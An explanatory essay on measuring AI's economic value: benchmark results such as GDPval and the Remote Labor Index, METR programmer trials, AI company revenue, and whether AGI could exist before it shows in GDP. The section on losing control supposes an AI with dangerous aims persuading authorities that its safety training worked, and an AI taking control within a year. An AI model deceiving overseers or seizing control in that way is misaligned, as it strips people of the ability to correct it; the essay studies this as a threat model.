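For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and either picked the better one or called a tie. The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

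The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also mattered a good deal. Claude did best on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 calculated more accurately and followed instructions better. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) complain that little is known about whether the experts judged as a paying customer would or were swayed by presentation.

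By February 2026 the top official score had risen to 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro. Outside groups still run the tasks on newer models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 rounds of work per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1. But as Brand and Burnham explain, this version uses an AI judge to rank models against one another and includes no human work, so it can't show how often AI now beats a professional.

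A win rate also overstates how much time a user would save, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for an expert who asks AI to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

On average, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes, and its work beat the expert's outright 39% of the time. If the expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who used it would finish only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner without the AI.

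By the same formula, if AI won every time and reviews took as long as before, the expert would need 113 minutes and work about 3.6 times as fast. To go faster still, the expert would have to review more quickly or skip the review.

These estimates may be too harsh, because work that loses to a professional's may still be usable. When a second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. But the formula also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

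### METR's trials with programmers

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated their time savings, whereas METR measured the effect of AI on working time in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

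This result suggests that asking users is an unreliable way to measure usefulness. As a measure of AI, though, it applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to people who had little to gain from help because they already knew their projects very well.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the result had probably reversed, though its estimates don't rule out AI having no effect. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

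By the second trial, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, and decided to change the design. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become useful to them, although the first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge this.

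Neither trial tests whether AI can do a job alone. A person who uses AI still has to explain the task, wait for the answer and check it, so the time saved can be small even when the AI does most of the typing. Faster work on single tasks also doesn't show that a whole firm produces more.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI without a human helper on 240 complete projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and video games. The researchers, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, got most of the projects by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

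An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the brief asks for. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as a success if most of them think the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so by value it did 1.2% of the work. Many of the failures fell far short. Failures included an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and about 18% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

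Scores have since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, less than eight months after the 2.5% result. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. Those scores amount to 51 and 50 successes out of 240 projects, so the gap is little evidence that Opus 5.5 is better.

Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. In the first round, agents had a default limit of one hour. For the Fable 5 result, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. The higher score is probably closer to what AI can do for a client who sets it up properly, but the increase exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

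The AI's work has also become more expensive. At launch, the average attempt cost $2.34. For Fable 5, the testers allowed up to $150 a project. A client who could get a job done on Upwork for $100 would have no reason to spend $150 on having an AI do it.

### Why did the two tests disagree at launch?

The two papers came out within weeks of each other, so a newspaper reader in October 2025 could have read both that AI was nearly as good as professionals and that it failed at 97.5% of professional work.

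| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Experts wrote tasks based on their jobs | Mostly projects that freelancers had already done |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What the AI receives | A full brief and the necessary files | A full brief and the necessary files |
| What it produces | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Mostly designs, 3D models, video, audio and web applications |
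| Pass rule | An expert prefers its work or calls a tie | Reviewers find it at least as good as the freelancer's and fit for a client to accept |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score found | 74% (February 2026) | 21.25% (October 2026) |

The greater length of the freelance projects does not seem to fully explain why AI did worse on them than on GDPval. In GDPval, AI did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as the tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they took people, AI succeeded as often on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly more often. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled musician but was beyond the models, while they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, also shows that short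 tasks can be hard for AI. Its tasks, from banking, consulting and corporate law, take people only about two hours, but the top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. The comparison is rough because the makers of APEX-Agents had adjusted its tasks to make them hard for AI.

Context doesn't explain much of the gap either. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length and left it to work out where to find things, but both tests normally supply all the necessary information, as Brand and Burnham observe. If anything, this makes GDPval the less realistic of the two, because a freelancer often starts with just a brief and some files, while an office worker has to know which of 400 files matters.

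The type of output probably explains much more. AI models were far better at text than at video or 3D design in 2025, and the early agents had poor tools for design work. Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that reviewers could inspect in a web browser, which favoured pictures, sound and video. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This is sensible if the aim is to track progress on work that AI can't yet do. But it means that 2.5% must understate the share of freelance work that AI could do.

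The pass rules for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are more similar than they sound. A tie with a professional on GDPval is roughly what Mazeika and colleagues require for the Remote Labor Index, and GDPval can be stricter, since usable work loses if the professional's is a little better. The important difference is how the judges treat a serious fault. Remote Labor Index reviewers were told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. A GDPval expert chooses between two finished documents, and may prefer the one with a clearer layout despite a small mistake.

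### How AI can do the parts and fail the job

One project in the Remote Labor Index is a bathroom redesign. The client supplied photographs, measurements and a scanned official plan of the property, and wanted an accurate floor plan, options for arranging the furniture, and realistic pictures of the new design.

GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator and not from the 3D model it also delivered, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. The client would have approved a bathroom that didn't match the design. A grader who saw only the picture might have given it full marks, because the problem was visible only in the 3D file. Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but its version wouldn't have satisfied a client either.

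An AI can score well on the parts of a project and still rarely complete the whole. Suppose a project has ten necessary parts, an AI gets each one right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will get all ten right in about 3% of projects (0.7^10). If it improves to 90% on each part, it will complete about 35% of them, so a modest improvement on the parts can produce a sudden rise in finished work. These numbers are only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and a client might fix one bad part by hand.

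The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, shows a milder version of this pattern. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4% overall, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. The overall score is more useful for judging how much AI can help, and the pass rate for judging whether it can replace a contractor.

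### What these tests leave out

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can learn on the job. Every task starts from scratch, so a model that remembered nothing from one task to the next could in principle score 100% on both. An employee in her third month, by contrast, has learned what her clients prefer and why last year's forecast was wrong. Nilsson wanted a system that people could teach, and Mann's trial would last long enough for an employer to notice if the AI couldn't learn.

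These tests also leave out most dealings with other people. The instructions for the Remote Labor Index tell agents not to ask questions, although a good freelancer would often ask several before starting a week's work. The index also excludes tutoring, teamwork and anything else that depends on talking to a client, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at such work. GDPval leaves out communication between people, as well as tasks that need specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

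In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, nobody has to answer for mistakes in the work. An architect who gets a measurement wrong may have to pay for a new wall, and her clients hire her partly because she would. An AI that made the same mistake in the Remote Labor Index would lose 0.4 of a percentage point from its score. Both tests also exclude physical work. GDPval includes nursing, but only the paperwork, so a high score there doesn't mean that an AI can insert a drip.

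Brand and Burnham therefore expect even AI with near-perfect scores to change jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, handing it over and checking it, as programmers have already begun to do.

Tests built from real work are benchmarks too. The 220 tasks behind GDPval's published scores have been public since 2025, so AI companies can train on them, deliberately or by accident. About 5% of them are also out of date. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private, but a developer could still hire freelancers to make hundreds of similar ones to train on.

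Human judges are the main safeguard in both tests, but they are expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge that it had tuned to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it was poor at operating design software, so it missed faults like the fake picture of the bathroom.

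Unlike buyers, the human reviewers for the Remote Labor Index had no money at stake. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison in the first round, which was usually enough because the AI's work often had glaring errors. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer and reviewers to disagree more often as AI's work improves, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to find.

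## Would real AGI earn trillions at once?

At the end of 2025, companies were spending very little on AI compared with what they spent on people. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes this as a sign that AI was still far from AGI, by which he means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He argues that companies would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on such AI.

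### Patel's argument

1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so their work is worth an enormous amount to the firms that pay them.
2. An AI as able as these workers would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AIs had learned. Hiring people is a gamble, because a bad candidate can look like a good one, but a firm could simply run another copy of a model that had already proved itself.
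3. Firms hire people all the time in spite of the trouble.
4. They would therefore take on AGI quickly and spend trillions on it.
5. They are not spending trillions, so today's models must lack the ability.

The usual reply is that firms take a long time to adopt any new technology. Patel calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use it to avoid admitting that the models can't do most of the work.

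Firms clearly pay knowledge workers a lot and hire constantly. But the argument that real AGI would earn trillions at once also depends on whether hiring an AI would be easier than hiring a person, and on whether AI companies would collect much of what the work is worth.

### Is an AGI like a skilled immigrant?

Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes argues that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. How quickly AGI would enter the economy then depends on whether it is more like a new machine or a new colleague. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, while most people need only a few months to become useful in a job.

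Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, criticises economists for classifying AGI as "capital", like injection-moulding machines. He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including research, learning new skills, and founding and running companies. Such an AI wouldn't have to wait for a manager to buy it, because it could set up a rival firm. Patel's definition of AGI doesn't require this much initiative. A system might do 95% of desk jobs when assigned them but be very bad at starting a business, in which case it would still depend on managers to buy it.

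The comparison also overstates how easily able workers get hired. A skilled surgeon who moves to a new country may spend years passing exams before a hospital lets her operate. Licensing rules can keep out a capable AI too. But most software, marketing and office work needs no licence, so licensing can't explain why spending on AI was low almost everywhere.

Patel is right that a firm could vet a model once and then run as many copies as it liked, but any flaw the vetting missed would be in every copy. A thousand copies might all make the same mistake on the same day, which a bank wouldn't expect of 1,000 employees. A careful bank would therefore start with a few copies.

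Byrnes is confident that AGI would be adopted quickly, but he thinks the world could change beyond recognition without GDP growing very fast, for example if the new technology were cheap while regulation kept everything else expensive. So someone can accept the immigrant comparison and still reject GDP as a test of AGI.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important ability AI lacks is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel's point is that the model would need more training for the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently, and for a hundred other small tasks. A human assistant learns them all by trying and being corrected.

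Patel finds more evidence in AI companies' spending on practice environments, where models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel and get rewarded for correct results. He argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company might pay for Excel practice to sell a better product next spring, whatever it expects to happen in three years.

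Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Patel a different answer in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the aim is to train on so many skills that the model begins to generalise, rather than to teach it every skill. OpenAI's first GPT model trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. Generalisation came only when its successor trained on text from across the internet. Amodei also thinks models already do something like learning on the job when they read. A programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can read it as part of the task.

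Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is in the files. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and nobody has written that down. He still pays people to pick the best clips from a transcript, because models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and he can't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei guessed, at about 50/50 odds, that AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years. He added that AI companies could earn trillions even if models never learned in this way. Patel doubts that, so we may eventually be able to tell from revenue which of them is right.

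In the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay, Patel also argues that AI might earn less than its abilities suggest because a few exceptional people produce a large share of the value in knowledge work. An AI that matched the median worker would therefore be worth much less than the average wage implies, and its value could jump once it matched the best workers.

### Moving the goalposts

If someone had shown Patel Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that intelligence and jobs involve more than he had realised. He thinks that by 2030 models will be generating hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and will be much better at learning on the job, but that he will again conclude they need something else.

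Patel says he is changing his definition of AGI, but he can keep the threshold at 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He only needs to change his opinion about which abilities are enough to reach it, which is fair, because people should change such opinions when they turn out to be wrong.

Patel treats low revenue as proof that AI lacks an ability. If low revenue always proves that, slow adoption can never explain it, and the argument assumes its conclusion. Patel needs evidence of inability that doesn't come from sales figures. There was some in 2025, when the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

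### Three orders of magnitude, not four

Patel says that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" too low, or 10,000 times, but the gap was smaller. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) describes OpenAI's August figure as roughly double the one at the end of 2025, which makes the earlier figure about $20 billion. Amodei put Anthropic's at $9–10 billion, which brings the total to about $30 billion. Patel gives knowledge workers' pay only as tens of trillions of dollars. If it is $30 trillion, it is 1,000 times the two companies' revenue, or three orders of magnitude more.

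A 10,000-fold gap would require knowledge workers to earn $300 trillion a year, about three times what the world produces. Patel may have been comparing earnings with a single company's revenue. In his interview with Amodei, he said that people earn more than $50 trillion from all kinds of work, which is about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at the time.

The gap has shrunk a good deal since then. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Nine days later, she put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

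| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | $30 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | $9–10 billion | about $30 billion | 1,000 times as much |
| October 2026 | about $50 billion | about $81 billion | about $131 billion | 230 times as much |

These figures are "run rates", which scale up revenue from a short recent period, often a month, to a full year. They are not audited annual revenue, and a good month can inflate them. A whole quarter is a steadier guide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI, from an unnamed source, and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Four such quarters would bring in $108 billion, leaving a gap of about 280-fold. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so any total is rough. The total also leaves out Google and every other seller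 of AI, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

Patel's forecast of hundreds of billions by 2030 now looks cautious. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone is targeting revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. But firms still pay people a couple of hundred times as much as they pay Anthropic and OpenAI, and that gap needs an explanation.

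### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei argues that AI's ability and its adoption are both growing exponentially, but adoption is some way behind. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and then to $9–10 billion in 2025. He said firms were adopting AI much faster than they had adopted any earlier technology, but that there were still limits to how fast they could do so.

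His best evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A programmer at a large company could set it up as easily as one at a start-up. Yet Amodei told Patel that start-ups adopt such products many months earlier than, for example, a large food company. There, lawyers and security staff have to approve the purchase, and executives have to explain to the people two levels below them why it's worth $50 million and how 3,000 programmers will start using it. Since Claude Code writes code equally well in both places, its ability can't explain the delay.

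Even a delay of some months matters if revenue grows tenfold every year. Each year of delay would then account for a factor of ten, and three years would account for the whole 1,000-fold gap. This calculation is generous to Amodei, because part of Anthropic's revenue growth came from improvements in its models. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold by now if it had stopped at its 2024 model.

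In October, Anthropic was slightly ahead of the pace needed to grow tenfold in a year. It started from $10 billion in January, so that pace would have taken it to about $68 billion by the end of October, and it reported $81 billion. But the Straits Times reports that growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, below the roughly 78% a quarter needed for tenfold annual growth. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company warned of a possible sharp slowdown in its own filing.

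Amodei doesn't claim to know how long trillions in revenue would take to arrive once AGI existed. He had a hunch that within one or two years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI as able as Nobel Prize winners. The revenue might follow one, two or even five years later, though he doubted it would take five. The timing matters to him because he has to order computing power a year or two ahead. He said that if he bought $1 trillion worth a year for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

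Patel suspected that this caution showed doubt about the technology, but Amodei said he was mainly unsure about the customers. Anthropic has since become bolder. According to EconoTimes, it has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. It expects half of that to fall due by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic must therefore expect revenue to keep growing quickly, but it is not betting on $1 trillion in 2027.

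Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei told Patel that AGI is not here yet, and that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. Patel said he could accept a slight slowdown from adoption. They still disagree about a few years of delay and about whether AI has to learn like an employee first.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, explains in *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage Can* why firms find AI hard to adopt. The "garbage can" is a theory that organisations mix problems, solutions and decision-makers together, and that many decisions come from chance encounters between them. Mollick thinks the theory can be taken too far, but he agrees that unwritten rules, specialised knowledge and undocumented processes matter a great deal, and an AI can't look up a rule that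 a few employees know but nobody has written down.

New employees can't look up the unwritten rules either, but they learn them by asking around and making mistakes. So Mollick's observation supports Patel's argument as much as it weakens it. An AI that learned on the job as people do could pick up these rules too, and if today's models can't, that is partly because their abilities are limited.

Mollick has also questioned whether AI needs to understand an organisation the way people do, according to a talk published by IT Revolution. It may not need to. A firm could check whether the right suppliers get paid on time and let the AI work out how to do it, even if the AI never learns why Friday's invoices go to a different desk. That would work better for paying invoices than for deciding which clients deserve special treatment, because people don't agree on the right result there.

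Some obstacles would remain however clever the AI was. According to Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works*, Mollick later argued in The Economist that the main bottleneck is IT rules, cautious procedures and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. A better model can't get around a rule that bars it from customer files. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so it has a reason to favor an explanation that blames customers instead of the product.

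### How well does revenue track ability?

Even if every firm wanted AGI on the day it arrived, AI companies might not earn trillions from it. Imagine an AI that costs $3,000 a year to run and does the work of an analyst paid $100,000 a year. A company with no competitors could charge nearly $100,000 for it. Five companies with equally good AIs would undercut one another until the price was close to $3,000. If the same thing happened across all $30 trillion of knowledge work, AI companies would earn about $900 billion, and most of the benefit would go to their customers.

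Patel himself expects competition to stay fierce. He says that the three leading companies keep overtaking one another and that rivals soon copy any breakthrough. If he is right, he should expect AGI to earn much less than the wages it replaces.

A shortage of chips would keep prices up for a while, but it would also limit sales. If there were only enough chips to run five million of these analysts, firms would bid for them, and the price might stay near $100,000. Total revenue would then be $500 billion. New data centres take a year or two to build, so AGI seems unlikely to earn trillions "at once" even if customers don't hesitate to buy.

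Revenue can also grow faster than the models' abilities. Start-ups spend their investors' money on AI, and large firms buy it for fear of being left behind. Such sales could vanish in a downturn without the models getting any worse. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to be selling below cost. PYMNTS reports that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter and made an adjusted profit. Customers are therefore paying enough to cover most of Anthropic's costs, though they may still not be getting their money's worth.

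A product also doesn't need to be close to AGI to sell very well. When Anthropic's annual revenue was already about $10 billion, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall. A tool that makes highly paid workers a little faster can earn tens of billions of dollars without replacing any of them.

For these reasons it is risky to forecast AGI by extending the revenue trend until it reaches the wage bill. The answer also depends almost entirely on the growth rate one assumes. Starting from the combined $131 billion of October 2026:

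| Growth each year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| Threefold | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Tenfold | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Amodei thinks that even a country of geniuses would bring threefold to tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's target for 2028 implies less than a doubling each year, though a company about to sell shares may prefer a target it can beat.

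### What investors expect

Share prices reflect expectations about the future as well as this year's sales, which is one reason Kokotajlo prefers the market value of AI projects to GDP as an indicator. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it lists its shares. If investors pay 20 times yearly profit for an established company, $1.4 trillion corresponds to a profit of $70 billion a year. A company that collected even a tenth of the world's knowledge-work wages would make far more than that.

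Investors might therefore think AGI is unlikely to come soon, or they might expect it soon but think competitors, customers or governments will end up with most of the money. We can't tell which from the share price alone.

Interest rates don't have this problem, because they don't depend on which company wins. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if people expect transformative AI soon. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody also has little reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up, so low long-term rates suggest that investors expect neither outcome.

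A standard formula in economics gives an idea of the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth)

If impatience is 1% a year and the dislike of uneven consumption is 1, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and 11% when growth is 10%. A 5% yearly risk that everyone dies would add about five percentage points to the rate, because people would care less about a future they might not see.

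Low interest rates reflect only what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. The few who do expect AGI soon may not have enough money to move the market for government bonds. High rates would also be hard to interpret, since rates rise when governments borrow more or when companies compete for money to build data centres. And some people would save more if they expected to lose their jobs to AGI, which would push rates down.

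Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

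## Could AGI exist for years before it shows in GDP or wages?

If AGI is defined by ability alone, it could exist for a while before growth or wages changed. People disagree about how long the delay would last and what might happen during it.

### Two delays

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo argued against using world GDP to forecast AI. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen on the day a dangerous system goes into use, or gradually over several years.

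He argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI's abilities and would come later than they do. A loss of control would also be an effect of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay, so he sees no reason why the two should arrive together. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work in 2030, but economic growth doesn't pick up until 2036. If an AI able to take control appears in 2032 and needs one year to do it, people lose control three years before growth changes. If it appears in 2040 instead, people have five years' warning from the growth figures.

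Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor guide whether or not the important abilities arrive together. If they arrive together, AI might go from doing little to doing everything so quickly that growth rises only after it's too late. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the ones that raise growth.

### How people could lose control before growth rises

AI systems tend to be very expensive when they first gain an ability. Kokotajlo imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Working 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $20 million, 200 times the salary of a $100,000 analyst. Hardly any firm would use it for office work, but a government could run 50 of them for $1 billion a year. The AGI would cost the same as the analyst in a little over two years if its price fell tenfold each year, or in nearly five if it fell threefold.

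States or firms might also keep their best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo describes a cold war in which most good AI research isn't for sale. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that secrets would be hard to keep because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. In 2025 they thought Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could keep a long lead, but two rivals could each have the technology and refuse to sell it.

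Gaining political power may take fewer skills than speeding up the whole economy. To raise world growth, AI would have to help design products, build factories and win customers from established firms. A single system advising a political faction could matter a great deal even if it cost $1 million a day to run. Instead of seizing power, an AI with dangerous aims might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

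Research tools could also improve faster than products spread. If a product takes five years to reach most firms and a better generation of AI appears every six months, ten generations will have appeared by the time the first one affects growth. Any of them might be dangerous soon after it is created.

One objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should rise at least a little before AI can cause one. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks before growth rose noticeably, and that by then it could well be able to cause a catastrophe too. The 30% is a guess. His reply is also weaker for revenue than for GDP, because AI would probably earn a lot of money on its way to automating 30% of tasks.

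### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the rise of European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already fairly clear that Europeans would dominate the world and that other peoples could do little to change this. But world output still seemed to follow the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

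The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has compared AI's arrival to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years of change from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

The example is weaker than it looks, because growth had already sped up in some of the leading countries. Britain's population is thought to have grown nearly three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. Population isn't the same as output, but someone watching Britain would have had more warning than someone watching the world. Technology doesn't fully explain the conquests either. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years with the help of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

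Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies. He thinks people could lose control before growth rises, at the same time, or years later, and concludes only that GDP is a noisy guide to what he cares about.

### What slows adoption?

How long AGI could exist without showing in GDP or wages depends on how quickly people can put it to use. In their main paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the spread of those products. They think each stage has its own speed limit.

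The first problem is making a product reliable. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help when the doctor hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

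Products often improve through practice, but practice can be slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game against itself did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Someone then has to fit the product into a firm's work. In a 2025 guide to their views in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. The engineers work directly with farmers on tasks such as advice about spraying pesticide.

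Workers have to change their habits too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures are now old, but they show that people can ignore a new ability for a long time even when they already have access to it.

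The law can delay a product that works and people want. Regulators supervise medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Even without a ban, institutions can take decades to modernise. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

Finally, firms have to reorganise. These steps can overlap, so the total delay may be much shorter than the time for each step added together. Five steps of two years each would take ten years one after another, but a firm that worked on all of them at once might finish in three or four.

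### Factories and electric motors

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up for about another decade, according to *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026). The economic historian Paul David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric power.

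Light bulbs were available by 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Steam engines still supplied about 80%, Devine (1983) found. Productivity gains came later still, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

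| Date | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth of total factor productivity in American manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | First use in a factory | |
| About 1900 | Less than 5% | Less than 1% a year, for about three decades before 1919 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | More than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929 |

Electricity did little for productivity in 1900 because electric motors supplied only 5% of factories' power. It is harder to explain why factories took so long to adopt the motors and to benefit from them.

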